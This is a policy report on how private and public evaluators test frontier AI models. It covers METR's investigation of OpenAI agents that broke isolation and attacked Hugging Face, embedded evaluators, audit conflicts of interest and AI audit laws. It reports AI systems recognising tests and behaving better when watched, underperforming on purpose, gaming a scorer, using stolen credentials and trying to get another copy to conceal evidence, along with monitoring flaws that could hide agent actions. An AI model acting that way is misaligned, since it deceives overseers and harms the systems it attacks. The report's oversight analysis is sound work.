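A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on an evaluator's figures. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it treats a situation as real and 0.5% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.4%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 1%. The new version will look more than twice as safe, although it misbehaves just as often in situations it treats as real.

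Evaluators can't simply correct for this, because they don't know how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Capability tests have the same problem if a model underperforms on purpose. Public evaluators are just as exposed, as AISI found when an agent identified the institute from inside a sealed test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's later work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues.

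METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour fairly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

The argument is plausible, but it makes test results much less useful. If good behaviour in a test could mean that a model is safe or that it is hiding something, evaluators need other evidence to tell which. METR thinks getting that evidence requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, including records of what models do when no outside evaluator is testing them.

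### The Hugging Face investigation

METR got to study such records after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

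For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample could easily have misled them, because it was likely to leave out agents that had communicated with the others without attacking anyone. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR took 100 random messages, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. The original plan, a single two-day visit, would have missed most of these transcripts.

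OpenAI also gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used, interviews with nine researchers, and free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data. METR estimates that this computing was worth about $400,000. By the rough estimate used earlier, CAISI has about $1 million a year for computing, so a similar investigation would have used 40% of that in six days.

#### What METR concluded

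OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents had started with tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the task requires. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. That search led to the attack, and METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

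The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers. They held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never turned on that check, so the answers would have been accepted.

These findings are more useful for preventing another incident than a misbehaviour rate would be, because developers and public evaluators can check their own tests for tasks that nobody can solve honestly and for shared software through which supposedly isolated agents can communicate.

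#### What the investigation left out

OpenAI set the dates and limited METR to seven questions. METR could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies worked. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope. METR could not test the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers no longer had access.

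There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and often described the agents too charitably. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials and a misleading description to propose malicious code. METR did not catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

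A model from another developer could have checked some of this work, but OpenAI would have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided that problem.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to publish only 30 extracts of the agents' original reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

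METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again, and that this affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR stands by its conclusions, and the report contains plenty that is embarrassing for OpenAI. But investigators who depend on developers for access have a reason to be gentle, and readers can't tell what a more independent investigator would have written.

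### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and practices. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made embedded evaluators the first step in his plan to slow AI development, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. Both companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

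#### What an embedded evaluator can see

Outside testers have usually received models shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. An embedded evaluator can examine the model during that period and check whether training rewards the wrong behaviour.

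Embedded evaluators can also check whether the company's monitoring works. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

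No test of the finished model would have revealed these weaknesses, because they were in the software around the model. Outside reviewers can learn about some such weaknesses from material the company supplies. For an earlier review of Anthropic, METR received internal papers, written answers and interviews with key employees. But a reviewer who relies on supplied material may never learn about a problem that nobody thought to mention. An embedded evaluator can also search the company's records and ask engineers questions as they come up.

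#### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Staff may talk to its members as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

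METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission. SecureBio and others in the lowest tier need approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

#### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement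 with four firms*.

Apollo Research's job in its four-month project is to find evidence for or against four agreed claims, for example that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's controls. Testing specific claims makes it harder for either side to give a vague conclusion. However, a danger that doesn't fit one of the claims may go unexamined.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
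|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Only with authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo Research may suggest people |
| What the developer may withhold | Customer data, legally protected information and model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
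| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo Research reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data simply because it was unfavourable. But Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee's account of a problem that left no written record might therefore have no effect on the public report.

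Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right about the gap, at least for Apollo Research, because an ordinary employee can usually choose which colleagues to talk to and doesn't need a separate agreement for each subject. OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects further placements, so the terms may improve.

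#### The risk of dependence

Embedded evaluators depend on the company for access, which Anthropic and OpenAI granted voluntarily. If a company ends the arrangement, the evaluator can no longer examine its models, just when something may have gone wrong. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports researchers' concern that developers could gain too much influence over independent reviews by controlling information and publication.

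Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner after a critical report.

Evaluators can also depend on a company in less obvious ways. Those who share an office with its staff may come to see risks the way the staff do. Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still do excellent work, but a government that wants an independent opinion should probably give more weight to the other three.

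Confidentiality also prevents METR's team at Anthropic from sharing its work, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This keeps Anthropic's secrets from leaking through an organisation that also works inside OpenAI, but it leaves fewer people who can spot the team's mistakes. Because METR now has an important role at both companies, a weakness in its methods could affect what the public knows about each of them.

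Publication rights reduce some of these risks by letting evaluators tell readers that evidence is missing, though readers still can't see it. METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. Apollo Research may explain how OpenAI's restrictions limit its conclusions. Both rights are clear improvements on the July pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose redactions.

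Publishing findings doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions about development. The first real test of whether findings affect those decisions will come when an embedded evaluator finds a serious problem shortly before an important launch.

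### DualChem and work with government

Private evaluators can also build tests for public bodies. Scale AI, for example, worked with CAISI to make DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark announced in October 2026. According to FedScoop, the two had agreed in February 2025 to work together under a cooperative research agreement, which lets government and industry do joint research.

CAISI chose the subject of DualChem, and Scale provided much of the capacity to build it. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design and methods of synthesis. They are realistic, and their answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a dangerous substance. Many earlier tests used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse.

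This lets researchers study models' judgement as well as their knowledge. Ideally, a model would be more willing to answer questions with high benefit and low risk than those with low benefit and high risk. Scale found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also differed significantly from the experts'. So a model's safeguards may block an obvious request for a weapon but allow a less obvious question that carries more risk.

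Even the best models got about a third of the questions wrong, so DualChem can still measure improvement, unlike AISI's hardest cyber range. But the accuracy scores don't measure how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory. Measuring that would require a study like AISI's on virus protocols.

Keeping the questions secret will also become harder, because each test of a closed model gives its developer a chance to store them. CAISI will need contracts that prevent this, or enough new questions to replace the old ones regularly.

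DualChem came out about 20 months after the partnership was announced. Some of that time probably went into setting up the partnership, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the company could easily repeat the work in other fields. If so, CAISI could get tests that it doesn't have the staff to build. Fenkell thinks the government should still analyse the results and make the policy decisions. To do that, CAISI needs its own chemists to judge whether Scale asked the right questions.

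## Who selects, pays and accredits private evaluators

CAISI chose the subject of DualChem, but when a private evaluator tests a frontier model, the developer usually picks the evaluator and decides how much it can see. An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, who may publish the findings, and who can end the relationship.

| | Contractor paid by the developer | Non-profit funded by donors | Embedded evaluator | Government agency |
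|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The developer | The developer, by inviting it | The developer | The government, but a developer can refuse where access is voluntary |
| Who pays? | The developer | Donors, though developers may provide free use of models | Varies; METR takes no payment for assessing risks | Taxpayers |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer, in the contract | Both, by negotiation | Both, with some freedom to follow new leads | The agency, within the access it gets |
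| Who may publish? | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement | The evaluator, after the developer's redactions | The agency, unless its political superiors object |
| Who can end it? | The developer | The developer, or the donors | The developer | The developer where access is voluntary, or politicians |

None of the four is independent on every question. A non-profit funded by donors doesn't have to please a paying customer, but it still needs the developer's invitation. Its donors may also have their own interests. For example, a foundation with most of its money in AI shares could give an evaluator much the same reason to be lenient as a developer's fee would.

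Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can choose their own subjects and publish what they like, but the developer can suspend their accounts. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends a legal safe harbour to protect outside researchers from suspensions and legal reprisals. This would make it harder for a developer to end unwelcome research, though it wouldn't give researchers access to internal records or to models without safeguards.

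### The conflict-of-interest argument

The argument that evaluators chosen by developers will be too lenient has five premises:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator and can drop it.
2. The developer benefits from a favourable public report.
3. The evaluator wants to keep the work, or at least the access.
4. The evaluator can be lenient without writing anything false.
5. People who rely on the report can't easily check it.

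If all five hold, reports will tend to be more favourable than the facts justify.

The developer's power and its interest in a good report are hard to dispute. Some evidence also suggests that evaluators care about keeping access, since METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging future invitations affected how it wrote its Hugging Face report. Evaluators also have considerable discretion over results. In METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR published all the figures, but a more timid evaluator could have published only the lowest and defended that as a reasonable choice.

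Letting developers choose their evaluators can favor lenient testing even if every evaluator is honest. If two evaluators disagree in good faith about how strict a test should be, the developer can hire the more lenient one every time, and over the years that evaluator will get more money, staff and experience.

#### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Evaluators sell credibility, so one reply is that a lenient report would cost them more than they would gain. Whether this is true depends on four quantities. Let V be the value of future work from the developer, q the amount by which a harsh report reduces the chance of getting that work, L the loss if people discover that a report was too lenient, and p the chance that they discover it. Leniency pays when

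qV > pL

For example, if the future work is worth $2 million and a harsh report makes it 30 percentage points less likely, leniency gains the evaluator $600,000 on average. If exposure would cost $10 million, the chance of exposure has to be above 6% for the expected loss to outweigh that gain. Few evaluators would do this calculation consciously, but it shows that the argument from reputation depends on both the loss from exposure, L, and the chance of exposure, p. A large L deters little when p is close to zero, and p may be very low for secret tests of models that outsiders can't examine. A dangerous ability that an evaluator missed may also go unnoticed for years if nobody misuses it.

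#### Do developers want the truth?

Another reply, which is largely true, is that developers want real findings because they don't want their models to attack anyone. OpenAI fixed flaws that METR and Redwood Research found in its monitoring, and Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its own monitoring.

But a company can want to hear about a problem privately without wanting it made public the week before a launch. Developers' interest in real findings is therefore a better reason to trust what evaluators tell developers than what they tell everyone else. This reason also applies least to careless developers, who most need checking.

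### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of the argument is an experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The High Court there had required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the two-year experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

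The old system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and required their members to have relevant degrees. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor whose reports were inaccurate.

These rules weren't enough. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that plants paid about $500 on average for an audit, while a thorough one at a textile plant cost about $850. Most of the plants were in textiles, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

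#### Design

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a new system and left the rest in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $960, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Independent technical teams rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
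- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned more. The most accurate third got about $1,120 per audit and the least accurate about $740.

Towards the end, the same technical teams also measured pollution at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual levels.

#### Results

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. For one air pollutant, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the readings from rechecks did.

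The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A common measure of organic pollution in waste water fell by about half.

Some auditors worked in both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors too reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the problem was the arrangement and not just a few bad auditors.

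The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit in the second year.

In a second part of the experiment, the regulator raised its own inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a random half of a larger group of plants. It sent out more citations and threats but imposed few additional costly penalties, and pollution didn't fall significantly. Finding more violations had little effect because the regulator rarely imposed costly penalties for them.

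#### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is strong evidence that who selects and pays an auditor can distort its reports, even when the auditor is certified, but much weaker evidence of how large the distortion is among AI evaluators.

One reason is that the main private evaluators of frontier models don't resemble the small commercial firms in the study. The companion report suggests that the large, mostly non-profit institutions that audit Gujarat's biggest plants may care more about their reputation and have less reason to distort results. METR is also a non-profit, but it depends on developers for access, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on that dependence.

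Pollution measurements are also easier to recheck than AI evaluations. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney a week later and compare both readings with the legal limit. Two competent AI evaluators may use different scaffolds, token budgets and scoring rules, so a difference between their results doesn't prove that either was lenient. Anyone rechecking an AI evaluation would have to start from the first evaluator's transcripts and settings and judge whether its choices were reasonable.

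However, rechecking is more practical because there are few developers. Six large developers with two audits a year each would produce only 12 reports, and a 20% sample would be two or three. A government could instead recheck the most important part of every report.

Random assignment would also need changes. An auditor can measure a factory's emissions in a day, but an AI evaluator needs weeks to learn how a company's models, monitoring and records work. Assigning a new evaluator every year would waste much of that knowledge. A fixed term of two or three years, during which the developer can't dismiss the evaluator, would protect its independence and give it time to learn.

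### The clearinghouse proposal

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a system for AI similar to Gujarat's. It objected that public claims about AI safety rest on tests by developers or evaluators the developers chose, whereas credible car crash tests depend on independent evaluation and drug companies can't certify their own drugs as safe.

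Under the proposal, Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms and accredit those that meet minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, including new firms entering the market. The clearinghouse would decide which auditor examines which company.

Under this proposal, the developer would no longer choose the auditor or pay it directly. Its proponents expect Supreme Court decisions to leave federal agencies with less independence and expertise, so they want the government to supervise private auditors rather than do all the work itself.

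The main weakness is that the fee is voluntary. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out of the clearinghouse and hire a more lenient evaluator. Plants in Gujarat couldn't opt out of the new system because the law required the audit. Companies would need a strong reason to join, such as protection from some lawsuits or a rule that government agencies buy only from members, though making the fee compulsory would be simpler.

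Accreditation alone would probably achieve much less than the full proposal, since Gujarat's auditors already had certificates. The US also accredits auditors of company accounts. A 2002 law put the auditors of public companies under a non-profit body that decides who may do audits and can impose fines. Three former heads of the stock market regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left this out. Duflo and colleagues, who describe this omission, knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

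### The draft Great American AI Act

The most detailed American plan for licensing AI auditors is in the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The draft would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

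The director of CAISI would license "independent verification organizations". An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its tests, its methods and a plan for keeping both up to date. The director could approve an applicant only after finding every part of its plan adequate.

Each developer would have to retain a licensed auditor within a year of the act becoming law, and audits would follow every six months. The auditor could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. The developer could impose narrow restrictions to protect its trade secrets, but the auditor would have to describe any important limit in its report.

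The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own rules and whether it had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as low enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh them. The second test would make it harder for a company to pass by writing weak rules for itself. But auditors would have to weigh benefits such as new medicines against a small chance of mass death, and two honest auditors could reach very different answers.

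If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the auditor would give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. This rule makes sense when a newer version of a model can do things the last one couldn't.

#### What the draft leaves to the developer

The developer would still choose its auditor and presumably pay it. To counter this conflict of interest, the draft relies mainly on disclosure rules and the threat of losing the licence. The director would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the required level of safety. This raises L, what an auditor loses if exposed, but it only works if CAISI can find out that the auditor was wrong.

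CAISI could order extra audits to reproduce a finding. These audits would resemble the rechecks in Gujarat if CAISI insisted on a different auditor, but the draft doesn't require it to.

Under the draft, a developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Transformer points out that the draft doesn't require developers to follow their auditors' recommendations. If a developer's failure to comply with the audit rules created an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer the case to the attorney general within seven days.

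Audit reports would go to CAISI and to state attorneys general who asked for them, and they would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Outsiders would therefore have trouble noticing a lenient auditor, and p, the chance that leniency is detected, would stay low unless officials checked the auditors' work.

The draft also protects auditors from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. A plaintiff would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A small non-profit could hardly accept the work without some protection, but such broad immunity removes another reason for auditors to be careful.

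The audit rules would expire three years after the act became law. The first audit could come after one year, leaving time for about five rounds. The draft had not been formally introduced by the summer of 2026, and Transformer reports that a provision overriding state AI laws had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. The licensing part could return in another bill.

### The law as it stands

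States have moved faster than Congress. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of the largest developers' safety practices, starting in 2028. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

| | Who accredits the auditor | What the audit covers | What becomes public | What follows a bad result |
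|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No licensing body; the law sets qualifications | Whether the developer follows its safety framework | A redacted summary | The attorney general can seek up to $3 million for each violation of the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state registers auditors and offers a voluntary credential | Controls needed to comply with state law | Details about registered auditors | The report must propose remedies |
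| White House Accord | Nobody | Whether internal controls and monitoring work | No fixed requirement | A committee of the company's board is supposed to see that it fixes the problem |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | Compliance, and whether safety measures are adequate | No requirement to publish audits | CAISI learns of it, but the developer may ignore the advice |

#### Illinois

The Illinois law uses the same size thresholds as the federal draft. A developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it defines dangerous levels of risk, reduces risk, protects its models from theft and decides whether to release a model. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the framework must also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

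The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, so a company with a vague framework could get a clean audit more easily than one that made strict promises. The state can still object if the framework omits something the law requires.

The full report goes to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which gives officials with legal power a chance to act on it, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). But a $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and the largest could easily afford it. Gujarat's extra inspections suggest the audits will change little if companies come to expect only letters and small fines. Companies might worry more about embarrassment, so the quality of the public summary matters.

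#### California

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. From January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must be registered, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors can also apply for a higher, government-approved status. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws behind these rules on 9 September 2026, and nine days later he ordered the state to meet some of the deadlines about a year earlier.

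Auditors may not assess their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit, or accept an audit where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Read literally, the financial-interest rule might exclude any auditor that hopes the client will hire it again. The state almost certainly doesn't intend that, since the laws don't provide a central pool to pay auditors instead.

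California's new AI laws let companies choose their own auditors, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said that industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An audit can help reduce a company's legal liability when its AI causes harm, which gives companies a good reason to get one but also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to them.

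The governor's order includes possible stronger measures, such as placing approved auditors inside frontier developers. If the state assigned these auditors, developers couldn't dismiss them at will.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and has no legal force. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

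The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. The internal team and the outside assessor both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

The Accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards together. They will therefore choose their auditors and help write the standards those auditors use. Reporting to an independent board committee is better than reporting to the managers who want to launch the model, but the committee's members still have a duty to the company. The Accord's main value may be that companies have now publicly accepted the need for outside audits, so they will find it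 harder to oppose a law requiring such audits.

### Are there enough auditors?

The Illinois legislature discussed who could do the audits before it passed the requirement. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the state House, said small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do them. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports both views.

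They are partly talking about different kinds of work. An accounting firm can check whether a company held the review its framework promised, kept the records and told the right manager. It has much less experience judging whether a biology test was too easy or whether the testers stopped a hacking run too early. Enough firms will probably be able to do the first kind of work by 2028, but only a few organisations can do the second.

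Cost isn't the main obstacle. If six developers each needed a full-time team of six, like METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so each team would cost $2.1 million a year, or about 0.4% of revenue for a developer that only just met the $500 million threshold.

Finding 36 suitable people would be harder. Developers compete for the same specialists, and strict independence rules would exclude some of the best-informed ones. Former employees would have to wait a year before auditing work they had been responsible for. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might have to avoid auditing safeguards it had helped to improve. Some other evaluators sell products or services to developers. Random assignment would make little difference if only one qualified auditor remained for each company.

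The clearinghouse's pooled fees are meant to provide a steady income, which would help new firms start because they could hire people before they had their first client. Lowering the accreditation standard would increase the number of auditors much faster, but it would also let in firms that couldn't recognise a weak test.

### Can a government accredit what it can't test?

The amount of expertise a government needs to accredit evaluators depends on what it checks. California can register an auditor by looking at its address, its services and the standards it claims to follow. A small office with no AI specialists could do this.

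The federal draft would require much more. CAISI's director would have to decide whether an auditor's methods were adequate for each kind of catastrophic risk, and revoke the auditor's licence when technical progress made those methods obsolete. In cyber security, methods can become obsolete within months, as AISI learned when new models solved its hardest cyber range. An official would need to know, for example, that a test capped at 2.5 million tokens can miss most of what a model can do. The draft allows panels of experts to advise the director, but the most suitable experts will often work for the applicants, their competitors or the developers.

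CSET recommends giving CAISI enough money and staff to keep leading in evaluations and sharing what it learns from them. Licensing auditors also requires this capacity, because people who regularly test frontier models are more likely to notice when an auditor's method has become too weak.

A government doesn't have to do all the technical work itself. In Gujarat, engineering colleges and similar institutions did most of the rechecks, and assigning auditors at random took little more than a spreadsheet. But those institutions were measuring well-understood pollutants against fixed limits. In AI, someone in government would have to choose the recheckers and decide who was right when they disagreed with the auditor.

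CAISI would struggle to do this at its 2026 size. With fewer than 67 staff, it would have to license the auditors and read two reports a year on every large developer while continuing its own tests. According to Transformer, the draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI. That could pay for the extra staff if Congress provided the money. But a director would hold the power to grant and revoke licences, and the White House removed one director after four days.

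## Whether private evaluators can replace public ones

A private evaluator is a substitute for a public one on a task if the public body can stop doing the task and the government still learns what it needs. The two are complements if each makes the other's work more useful. The same two organisations can be both. Scale AI was a substitute for CAISI in building DualChem because it spared CAISI most of that work. But CAISI still needs a chemist to judge the questions, so the benchmark also made that chemist's work more useful.

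The answer to whether private evaluators could replace AISI or CAISI is therefore different for each thing these bodies do.

### Task by task

| Task | Who can do it now | Could a public body stop? |
|---|---|---|
| General capability tests | Developers, private evaluators and public bodies | Mostly |
| Tests that need classified knowledge | Governments, and contractors they clear | No |
| Inspecting a developer's internal practices | Embedded evaluators, where invited; the EU AI Office can demand documents | Most have barely started |
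| Incident investigation | Private evaluators, where invited; authorities with legal powers | No |
| Forecasting | Private researchers and public bodies | Mostly |
| Assessing foreign models | Anyone, if the weights are open | Only in part |
| Standards | Anyone can draft them; governments can make them binding | Only in part |
| Compelling access or acting on results | Governments with legal powers; developers, for their own models | No |

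Even IFP's $84 million version of CAISI would have few people working on general capability tests, such as those for coding and mathematics, because IFP thinks industry already does them well. IFP still wants CAISI to run and review some, partly because an independent score is useful and partly because a government may need a more precise answer than a company does.

Tests that need classified knowledge are harder to outsource. A private company can employ people with security clearances, as defence contractors do. But the government decides who gets a clearance, supplies the classified information and has to judge whether the company used it properly, so it still needs people who know the subject.

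Private evaluators have better access than public ones to developers' internal practices. METR's team at Anthropic sees more of how a developer works than AISI or CAISI is known to have seen, and by November 2026 the EU AI Office had only sent written questions. Public bodies would therefore give up little access if private evaluators took over this work, but there would still be a gap at companies that don't invite outsiders in.

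METR and Redwood Research showed that outsiders can reconstruct a complicated incident in a few weeks. But an invited investigator has to accept the company's terms, and OpenAI's kept METR from examining whether the company's safeguards had worked. An authority with legal powers could have insisted on an answer, though it would still have needed investigators like METR's to interpret the transcripts.

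Forecasting needs no legal powers and relies mostly on public data, so the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI can do it. A government could manage with two or three people who understand the forecasts well enough to notice when a new model departs from the trend and can add what officials know about unreleased models.

Anyone can test a Chinese model with open weights, but someone has to pay for the testing. IFP counts checks for propaganda and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) among the core tests for foreign models, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to hire an American evaluator to run them. A private evaluator also wouldn't have the classified information that CAISI could combine with its test results.

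Technical knowledge matters less than official authority in setting standards. According to Edwards, CAISI has started an initiative on standards for AI agents and works with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, on how to evaluate AI systems. A private body could write equally good standards, but it couldn't make them a condition of selling to the government.

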